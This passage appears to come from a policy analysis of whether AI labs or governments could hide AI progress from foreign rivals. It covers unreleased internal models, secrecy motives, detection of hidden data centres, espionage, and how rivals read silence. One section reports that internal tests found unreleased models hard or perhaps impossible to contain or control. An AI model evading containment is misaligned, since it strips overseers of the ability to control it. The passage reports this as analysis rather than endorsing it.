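The White House would be an exception. If the company hadn't told the president about the project and an employee revealed it, the government might shut it down. A president who already knew, and had agreed that China must not get the technology, would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. Kokotajlo therefore expects a small group of company leaders and officials to share the secret while Congress, the public and most outside scientists know little.

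He guessed, without giving data, that developers typically announced a new frontier capability about three to nine months after it first existed, and he expected the leaders of an AGI project to try to lengthen this delay. But he thought some methods of building AGI would be hard to hide, such as continually training a system on millions of conversations with customers.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was harmful because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind partly because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening even if the American public did not. He also became more worried that a small group with sole control of AGI would abuse its power. He now wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and the model weights to stay secret, though he says he is not confident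 in these views.

His argument is mainly a prediction about incentives. He expects leaders to fear foreign enemies among other groups, most of which are domestic. If he is right, a laboratory could become very secretive without thinking much about a foreign attack.

### Unreleased models in autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios news report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said the companies had struggled to make these models safe enough to release. Internal tests had shown that the models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. Others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

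The companies did not deny holding models back. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Both companies had already shown some of what these models could do. One of Anthropic's mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of a research version of Claude that the public cannot use. The problem, which concerns prime numbers, had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Anyone could see the results, but a rival could not learn from a proof how the company had trained the model or what else it could do. The United States treated stealth aircraft similarly, except that it also spread false information.

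The most detailed account of what one company withholds comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic gave it access to internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that using AI in research probably caused most of this acceleration.

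Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report because the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive". White conceded that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic would continue to assess.

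Public and private accounts of the same research can also differ in emphasis. Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was consistent with these numbers, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close they were to a doubling.

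The difference could matter because companies attach safety measures to such thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The same uncertainty would make it harder for a foreign government with no access to the private version to judge whether AI had begun to drive its own development.

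### How large is the gap?

The best available numbers are for Anthropic, which combines many test results into a single capability score called the AECI. Its public models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, scored 174.5 and 172.5. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) about METR's findings, reports that Model 4, which finished training in September or October 2026 and was still unreleased, scored 178.6. That is 4.1 points above Opus 5.5, about twice the difference between the two public models.

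A single comparison might fall just before or just after one of the company's releases. *If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post by Brinton, instead uses METR's chart to compare internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn its Fable model. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so these figures leave out any earlier period when only a small team had access.

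How many months this represents depends on the speed of progress. If a company's models improve by v points a month and the public versions are L months behind, the gap is

G = v × L.

If models improve by one point a month, a 5-point gap is a lag of five months. At two points a month, it is two and a half months. These speeds are only illustrations, but they show why a constant lag can hide more progress as improvement speeds up. Patel (2026) makes this point in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* and expects the lag itself to grow. Preparing a model for the public requires safeguards, legal work and extra training that a company does not need for its own research. If AI research is accelerating, spending the same time on a release means giving up more research progress.

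Brinton's figure is for the delay before release, while Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months is for the delay before announcement. The delay before announcement matters more for concealment, because a rival can respond to a model it has heard about even if it cannot use it. Some announcements in 2026 came sooner than Kokotajlo had guessed. METR published its assessment on 5 November, a month or two after Anthropic finished training Model 4. Most of Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos in late February, and according to Sacks, Amodei was telling officials about it by April.

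Such examples probably understate the typical delay, because outsiders can measure a delay only after it has ended, and models that nobody outside the company has heard of are left out of the average. The evidence shows that the strongest public models are some distance behind the strongest internal ones, but it cannot rule out a much larger gap elsewhere.

The speed of progress was harder to see than the existence of better models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models make this hard to believe, because with the most recent of them included, the estimated speed-up since October 2025 is about 1.9 times. An intelligence service that relied on public products could have badly misjudged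 the speed of AI progress even if it was roughly right about the level.

Mowshowitz also argues that nobody should have been very surprised, because people with inside knowledge had been warning about rapid progress for some time. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document accompanying Opus 5.5. Phoenix published Model 4's score two days after METR's assessment appeared. Anthropic was hiding much of the evidence and nearly all of the methods, but it wasn't hiding from China that it had a stronger model or that its progress had accelerated.

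### Releases restricted by the US government

Two developers limited access to new models in June 2026 because the US government wanted them to. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive from Trump that blocked foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, remained unavailable.

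On the same day, OpenAI said it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, about 20 at first. It expected to release the model more widely within weeks and said such government control should not become "the long-term default". Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order under which officials could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described companies' participation as voluntary.

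The stated reason in each case was cybersecurity. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the industry believed the action against Fable had a factual basis. Representative Lori Trahan objected that officials were deciding "company by company" without a law or any oversight. Whether or not the government was right about the danger, the restrictions controlled who could use the models but did not conceal them. The companies and the government discussed the models openly, and newspapers around the world reported on them.

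The episode does give companies a reason to be more secretive. Anthropic described a dangerous capability, and within a few months its own government had effectively banned the model. This was the first time a leading laboratory suffered a shock because its progress was visible. Patel worries that companies will stop releasing their best models, partly because each release could provoke the government or the public, while secret research would attract less attention. A company that hid its work for this reason would also hide it from the officials who might otherwise protect it from a foreign attack.

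### Secret government projects

Advocates of a state-led AGI project have made their case in public. The best-known proposal is still the one made in 2024 by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which has no power to start a project itself. A foreign intelligence service would certainly have noticed the proposal. It shows that some people in Washington want a government project, but it is not evidence that anyone has begun one.

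The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 is less like a secret programme than its name suggests. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that its leaders are to be the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Nothing in that description involves training a model. Having an intelligence chief as a leader could still worry a foreign government, especially one that knew little about the task force except its name.

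No secret government project to build AGI is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the public wouldn't know about a well-hidden one. A government could also admit to having an AI project and conceal how well it was going. Green and Long describe a similar arrangement for the US Air Force's B-21 bomber, which is public knowledge, while a special access programme, open only to people with specific permission, protects most of the details.

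### Stated motives

There is no documented case of a company or government hiding AI progress because it feared that a foreign state would respond with sabotage, an embargo or an attack. Those that hid progress gave other reasons or gave no reason.

| Case | What they withheld | Stated motive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models, autumn 2026 | Public access | Safety | Mills |
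| Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment | Evidence and methods | Commerce; fear of accelerating other developers | White |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Access, first for foreign nationals and then for nearly everyone | Compliance with a government order about cybersecurity | AsiaOne |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Access for all but approved customers | A government request about cybersecurity, and safety | AsiaOne |
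| OpenAI's Astra before its release | Public access | None given, but OpenAI later described a commercial benefit | Liberty |

The last of these cases shows that a delay can be profitable even when profit is not the reason for it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex programming product, wrote that Astra had probably been the company's "biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. It had raised productivity so much that his team brought some of its plans forward by six months. A company in that position benefits from each extra week that nobody else has the model.

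Protection against theft is not the main stated motive in any of these cases. Anthropic's redactions come closest, because they keep valuable methods from competitors. They also come closest to showing fear of a foreign reaction, since "other AI developers" presumably include Chinese ones. But Anthropic was worried that these developers would catch up, which is different from worrying that a government would attack. Avoiding regulation appears as a motive only in the predictions of Kokotajlo and Patel, though a company would be unlikely to admit to it.

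A laboratory's stated motives for keeping progress secret can mislead. A laboratory that feared a foreign attack would not want to say so, because doing so would reveal to the rival that it had something worth attacking. It could plausibly cite safety or commercial confidentiality instead.

The companies' actions are better evidence, and they suggest that fear of alarming foreign governments is not the main motive for secrecy. OpenAI published figures showing how much of its research work AI was doing. Anthropic let METR report that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and both companies publicised mathematical results from models that nobody outside could use. A leader trying to keep a foreign government calm would have had good reason to withhold all of this. The companies seem to have worried much more about competitors, misuse and their own ability to control the models.

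This evidence comes almost entirely from two American companies. Chinese laboratories may behave differently, especially if one is about to catch up and fears an American attempt to stop it.

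## Could a large AI project be hidden from a rival's intelligence services?

A state that feared an attack would try harder to hide its AI progress than the American companies did in 2026, and its rival would look harder too. The state probably couldn't hide that a very large project exists, because such a project needs chips, buildings and electricity on a scale that few other activities match. It would have a much better chance of hiding how capable its models are.

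### Chips and buildings

The most advanced AI models need thousands of specialised chips, which very few factories can make. A rival can estimate how many of these chips a country or company owns by reading sales records, customs data and company accounts. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who use this data in *How to Catch a GPU*, think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

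A buyer can hide its purchases by using front companies, renting computers or smuggling chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The cases documented in indictments and press investigations add up to only the bottom of that range. Even a perfect count of chips would show at most the scale of a project, not whether the owner was training a new model or running an old one for customers.

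Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size is recognisable because it is a fairly small building with cooling towers that normally belong to a much larger one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better with their own satellites.

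Large data centres are few enough to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 above 10 MW worldwide, but warns that satellite images probably can't show which ones are for AI. Epoch AI maps American data centres from satellite images and building permits, but says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

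A state could try to hide its computers on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine whether it could train a model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The water would cool the chips and hide most of their heat, and a listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to pick up the sound. Repairs would be the main problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, and many common faults need a technician to unplug a part or clean a cable. Building the site would also require some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, which a rival can track.

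Teague and colleagues think a disused mine would be easier, and an ordinary industrial building easier still. Lorries can deliver equipment to a factory, and people can work there, without attracting attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a state is actively concealing, though the upper end would be difficult to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching the records of companies that supply other data-centre parts, but concludes that it would be hard to find a well-hidden site with strong security using such methods.

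### Electricity

A disguised data center would still need power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates how hard it would be to hide a training run on the American grid. A run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, finished within two years, would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, as much electricity as 26,000 homes use. The developer might hide this load behind the meter of a larger customer. Parshall assumes the customer would have to use at least five times as much power as the hidden computers. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories.

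The developer could instead split the work among many small sites that train separate copies of the model and combine their results from time to time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would let owners leave the smallest clusters unregistered. The limit is about 16 H100-equivalents, so Parshall considers sites of that size. About 235,000 American sites could hide one. If k of H possible hosts contain hidden chips, n random inspections find at least one of them with probability

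1 − (1 − k/H)ⁿ.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 131 small sites. Inspectors would have to make roughly 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year, to have a 95% chance of finding one within two years. At that pace, they would have an even chance of finding one in under six months. American workplace safety inspectors already make about 30,000 visits a year.

| Size of training run (operations) | Hidden sites with 16 chips each | Inspections needed a year | Hidden sites with 2,048 chips each | Inspections needed a year |
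|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 12 | 77 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because inspectors need to find only one site. Even a small site uses enough power to be noticeable. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia stole electricity at some 4,000 places, each drawing about as much as 16 AI chips with their cooling. The electricity company compared the power entering each neighbourhood with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

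These estimates are for a government searching its own territory, with reliable meter readings and the right to enter buildings. A foreign intelligence service has neither, and a state hiding its own project could falsify the readings. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a scattered network secret, but it too assumes an international agreement. Parshall also assumes that inspectors always recognise hidden chips when they visit the right site. If they missed half, they would need about twice as many visits.

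Parshall's analysis also does not cover power generated off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. The paper also estimates that chips' computing power per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If this continues, chips two and a half years further along this trend than the H100 could do the work of Parshall's 32 MW project with about 10 MW, which is close to the limit for satellite detection.

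Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before signing an agreement with the United States, it could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later discovery. A reader quotes these estimates in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The median is much more than Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could hide at one site, but China could spread the chips across several sites, and the scenario is set in the late 2020s, when the world should have many more chips.

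Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's view that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That estimate depends on an agreement that also slows algorithmic progress. Without such an agreement, a hidden project could benefit from everyone else's discoveries.

### People, leaks and intrusion

A secret project also needs researchers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to the most advanced AI. A foreign service could keep a list of the best known and notice if several of them left their jobs and stopped attending conferences at about the same time. This would suggest that a project existed, and their specialities might indicate its direction. The state could disguise the departures by keeping recruits in their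 old jobs on paper. A researcher who stops publishing is also weaker evidence of a secret project than before, because the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their advances by 2024.

Leaks can reveal how good a model is. Axios learned from its sources how unreleased models had behaved in internal tests, which satellite images could not have shown. A government can reduce leaks by vetting staff, threatening leakers with prison and dividing the work so that few people understand all of it. But as Parshall notes, even a scattered project needs electricians, internet providers and technicians who may notice something odd.

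Human spies can ask questions that a leaked document doesn't answer, such as whether the researchers believe their own results. *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal (2026), argues that human spies will become more important as AI makes technical surveillance cheap, floods the world with disinformation and perhaps weakens the security of electronic communications. A state could feed a spy false reports, but it would have to discover the spy first.

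An intruder in a laboratory's computer network might learn the most, because internal test results show how capable a model is and how fast the next one is improving. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the strongest attackers as organizations with more than a thousand staff that can work on one target for years. They can recruit employees, hack the network and tamper with hardware at the same time, and may learn something about a model's design from a building's electricity use and electromagnetic emissions. A laboratory can disconnect its most important computers from the internet, but that makes them harder for its own staff to use.

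### Why capability is harder to see than scale

A rival that has counted the chips still needs to know how well the laboratory uses them. As a rough guide, a project's effective computing power is

E = C × A,

where C is the computing power of its chips and A is the efficiency of its methods compared with those the rival knows about. Suppose that a foreign service correctly counts 100,000 H100s but doesn't know that the laboratory has made its training ten times more efficient. The project can then do what the service would expect of a million H100s. An error of 20% in the chip count would matter very little by comparison.

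Parshall estimates that algorithms are currently improving about threefold a year. At that rate, a service whose knowledge of the methods was two years old would underestimate the project about ninefold, even if it counted the chips perfectly. This calculation is crude because some new methods let a model do things that no amount of extra computing would have achieved with the old ones, and in those cases the error would be worse.

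Better methods can also come from very small experiments. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory eventually needs a bigger test. The bigger test would help a rival detect a project without large computers of its own, but a laboratory with a big data centre could run it there without anyone outside noticing.

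A software breakthrough on existing computers is the hardest case to detect, because the laboratory doesn't have to buy chips, put up a building or use more electricity. It may not have to hire anyone either, particularly if AI systems do much of the research. Scher notes that such systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers. According to research that Parshall cites, someone with access to a data centre's electricity meter could tell whether its chips were training a model or answering users' questions. But the meter wouldn't show whether the new model was slightly better than the last one or could replace most of the laboratory's staff.

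A rival can use a laboratory's public models to estimate the minimum its AI can do. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that Chinese companies were using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to copy the abilities of American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Companies that do this learn in detail what the public model can do, but not how far ahead the laboratory's internal models are.

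A rival may also misread what it can see. The release of DeepSeek's model in early 2025 shocked American policymakers. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, attribute the shock to a widespread assumption that China couldn't produce competitive AI at scale. Knowing that DeepSeek existed did not prevent the surprise, and more satellite images of its data centres probably wouldn't have either.

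### How well do laboratories keep secrets?

Capability is hard to judge from outside, so concealment depends largely on security inside the laboratory. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories were no more secure than ordinary start-ups. In the short run, he worried less about the theft of model weights, which would give a rival a finished system, than about the theft of algorithmic secrets, which would help a rival build its own. He thought these secrets could be worth a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in computing power, and that thousands of people had access to the most important ones.

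Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. It is not publicly known whether they did. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that the American laboratories were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research every night. In 2025, after interviewing more than 100 specialists, the consultancy Gladstone AI took a similar but more cautious view in *America's Superintelligence Project*, saying that China and others had probably penetrated the laboratories.

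Laboratories have since paid more attention to the threat, and are recruiting former intelligence staff, including from the CIA, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). But their defences still seem well short of what they would need against a determined major power. RAND ranks the security of AI models from level one, which stops amateur hackers, to level five, which is meant to stop the most capable states. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both below level three.

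RAND designed these levels mainly to protect weights, which is in one respect easier than hiding progress. A thief must copy an enormous file out of a guarded network, while a spy trying to learn whether AI has taken over a laboratory's research may need only a few test scores or a conversation with the right employee. A laboratory could therefore keep its model safe from theft and still fail to conceal how good it is.

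If spies succeed, a foreign government may know more about a project than its home country's public or legislature does. For example, a foreign service that had broken into Anthropic's files could have read the parts of METR's assessment that the company withheld from a British parliamentary committee, though there is no public evidence of such a break-in. Similarly, Soviet spies learned about the US atomic bomb project while most of Congress knew nothing about it.

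If a foreign government had stolen information about the project, secrecy would leave the project without its own government's protection and still not hide it from the state that might attack. The laboratory's leaders may also make worse decisions because they believe they have more time than they do, and the foreign government would have good reason not to correct them.

Stolen information may also be incomplete. A spy might obtain an optimistic plan for the next model but miss the later report that its training had failed. The rival would then think the project was further ahead than it was, and officials who didn't know about the theft wouldn't know to correct the mistake.

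### Can the United States see into China better than China sees into America?

American analysts can learn a surprising amount about China from open sources. The Chinese military publishes equipment requests that CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* calls "strikingly explicit", probably because it wants offers from companies outside the traditional defence industry. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to find universities and research institutes that had bought restricted Nvidia chips. Legal chip imports are even easier to count because the sellers are public companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates them at over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a fairly narrow range of 395,000 to 570,000.

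Smuggling makes China's total computing power much less certain, though computing power should be the easiest part of an AI project to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about a third of the country's total, which implies roughly 1.3 million from other sources. Adding Epoch AI's low and high estimates for smuggling to that figure would give a total between 1.6 million and 2.9 million.

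CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will create a "fog of war" by concealing both its weaknesses and its strengths, partly to avoid a premature clash with the United States. It also predicts that China will concentrate its computing in clusters of 100,000 chips or more. Satellites can detect much smaller clusters, so China would have to hide what its models could do and how quickly they were improving instead.

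China can see much more of the American effort without spying. American companies publish results and sell access to many of their models, and researchers map their data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a firm that sells analysis of the sites to other companies. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* notes that China also makes some of the generators and transformers that American data centres need. Chinese manufacturers may therefore learn about a new site from the orders.

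Espionage also makes a large AI project harder to hide. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) described hacking as one of many ways China acquires American technology. China also buys data from commercial vendors and intercepts data travelling between countries. The risk from human spies is harder to assess. AI Frontiers cites a figure that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, which would complicate vetting for a secret American project. However, a researcher's origin does not show where their loyalty lies, and excluding so many researchers would badly weaken the project.

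When rivals use American models, the United States gains some information about their work. Chinese military researchers used Anthropic's Claude to write software for suppressing Taiwan's air defences, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. Their requests showed what they were working on. If they switched to a Chinese model that ran on their own computers, the United States would lose this information.

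On public evidence, China probably sees American AI more clearly than the United States sees Chinese AI. The comparison leaves out most of what American intelligence agencies know, because they keep their successes secret. It also applies only to today's commercial laboratories. A classified American project with no public product and much better security would deprive China of many of its current sources, though China could still see a very large data centre.

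## What does a rival conclude when it cannot see?

If the United States moved its best AI work into a classified project with no public product, China would have to judge that project partly by the lack of news about it. China could infer more from that silence if laboratories with nothing to hide were rarely silent.

### How silence becomes evidence

In an illustrative case, a rival initially gives a 20% probability to a hidden breakthrough at a foreign laboratory. It expects a laboratory with a breakthrough to stay silent 90% of the time, and one without a breakthrough to stay silent a share s of the time. After a period of silence, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, puts the probability of a breakthrough at

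(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × s).

How much a rival can infer from silence depends on how often laboratories without a breakthrough are also silent. Suppose 20 of 100 laboratories have a breakthrough, and 18 of those 20 are silent. If half of the other 80 are silent too, 18 of the 58 silent laboratories have a breakthrough, so silence raises the rival's estimate from 20% to 31%. If only 10% of the 80 are silent, the share is 18 of 26, and the estimate rises to 69%, just past the two-thirds threshold at which the rival in the earlier example attacks.

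The table below compares different assumptions about how laboratories behave when they have no breakthrough. The last column gives the initial estimate above which silence would push this rival past the threshold.

| How often laboratories without a breakthrough are silent | Estimate after silence | Estimate after ordinary publication | Initial estimate above which silence leads to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
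| 90% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 31% | 5% | 53% |
| 25% | 47% | 3% | 36% |
| 10% | 69% | 3% | 18% |

Silence is most alarming where openness is normal. A company that stopped reporting its test results after years of doing so would worry a foreign government more than a military laboratory that had never reported any. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov reasoned this way during the Second World War, when papers on nuclear fission disappeared from Western journals. A leader that expects to have something to hide would therefore do better to be secretive from the start than to go quiet when it succeeds. If every laboratory is silent 90% of the time, with or without a breakthrough, silence doesn't change the rival's estimate of the chance that a laboratory has had one. But a laboratory with no breakthrough can then no longer lower that estimate to 5% or less by publishing as usual.

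A laboratory could also keep publishing ordinary results and hide only its best ones. Suppose that half the laboratories with a breakthrough do this, while those without one are silent 10% of the time. Silence then raises a rival's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough only to 56%, but publication lowers it only to 12%. The American companies did this in autumn 2026, selling strong models while keeping stronger ones in-house. A rival that understands this will find their publications less reassuring.

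In practice nobody knows s, and it varies with the kind of information. The leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods by 2024, so a rival can now infer little from silence about methods. Silence about test scores would be more unusual. A laboratory may also go quiet because a training run has failed or because its lawyers are worried. An intelligence service that overlooks these explanations will underestimate s and be more alarmed than it should be.

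The rival could make a similar mistake by counting the same silence several times. With s at 50%, one silent month raises the estimate from 20% to 31%. An analyst who treated each further month as independent evidence would reach 72% after four months. But if the laboratory is silent because of a confidentiality policy, later months add very little evidence, since the same policy explains the silence in all of them.

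### Do governments assume the worst?

Bayes' rule describes how a rival would reason if it weighed the evidence calmly. Governments may instead make a worst-case assumption, planning as if an opponent's unseen capability were as dangerous as it could be. In the earlier example, a rival that assumed the worst would treat the breakthrough as certain and attack.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps summarises Jervis's work on the security dilemma in her chapter of a RAND volume written with colleagues. In Jervis's account, states assume the worst when they cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, and each side then fears that it will face a stronger enemy if it waits. New technologies make this worse because nobody is sure whether they favour defence or attack. Kreps thinks AI is an especially bad case, partly because progress is so hard to observe. Companies also do most of the work,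 and their aims can differ from their government's, so a rival might mistake a commercial decision for a national one.

A government's reputation also affects what its rivals conclude. Mueller warns in his chapter that foreign audiences can almost always find some action or remark that fits what they already suspect, and that actions count for more than words when the two conflict. A government that promised restraint while its laboratories went silent should expect rivals to give the silence more weight than the promise.

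Intelligence agencies have reasons of their own to lean towards alarm. An analyst who misses a real threat may get the blame for a disaster. A false alarm usually costs less, partly because it is hard to prove that a hidden threat was never there. If a missed threat costs the analyst m and a false alarm costs f, the analyst does best to give a warning whenever the probability of a threat exceeds

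f / (f + m).

If missing a threat is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the analyst should warn when the probability of a threat reaches 10%. The rival in the example starts with an estimate of 20%, so its analyst would be warning it before the laboratory went silent.

Agencies and armed services can also have a financial reason to overstate a threat, because a larger threat helps them ask for more money. Rendall and colleagues see something similar in the American debate about China. Much of the lobbying for an AI race comes from the technology industry, and they compare this with past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The supposed missile gap of the late 1950s is a well-known example of such exaggeration. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence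 is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", although some of the people promoting it probably believe it.

These are good reasons to expect bias, but they do not show how large it is. Leaders know that agencies exaggerate, so they may discount the warnings they receive. An analyst's decision to send a warning is also much less serious than a president's decision to attack, and a government that assumes the worst can instead spy more, protect its own data centres or speed up its own research. Kreps's historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions. There were crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba and several near misses, but neither superpower launched a preventive attack on the other. The two countries also had many disputes that did not come from this lack of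 information.

Uncertainty can make states more cautious. In another chapter of the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect considerable doubt about how large any lead in AI is and how long it will last. They think this gives whoever is ahead less reason to try anything dramatic. Mueller adds that leaders tend to avoid going to war when they know the risk is large. A rival considering an attack on a project it cannot see would have to accept the risk of hitting the wrong targets, or of starting a war over a breakthrough that never happened.

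A rival may also overestimate its own strength, as Russia did in 1904. Rendall and colleagues add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer systems. Concealment makes such mistakes more likely by encouraging overconfidence rather than fear.

### Is the uncertain period the most dangerous?

Kreps argues the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, in what she calls the "pre-AGI zone". Everyone expects a transformation, but nobody knows how close the others are or what they would regard as intolerable. The longer this lasts, the more chances there are to miscalculate. She therefore thinks faster development could be safer than slower, provided the main players can follow one another's progress.

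Kreps's argument depends heavily on her assumption of "a moderate level of transparency", by which she means that key governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training or other signs of capability. Developers could still keep their designs and training data private. Her argument therefore does not support a secret sprint, which would be fast but leave rivals as uncertain as before.

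It is doubtful that Kreps's assumption would hold in a race. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy. Kreps recognises that a state which opens up while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage, and that a government hoping for a temporary lead may resist exposure. Vaynman and Volpe, however, expect breakthroughs to remain fairly public because private companies will continue to lead and have strong commercial reasons to publicise them. But they also warn that a visible civilian industry could provide cover for military work, and that rivals would suspect this. For example, a foreign government might know how a company's model scored on tests but not how the army was using it.

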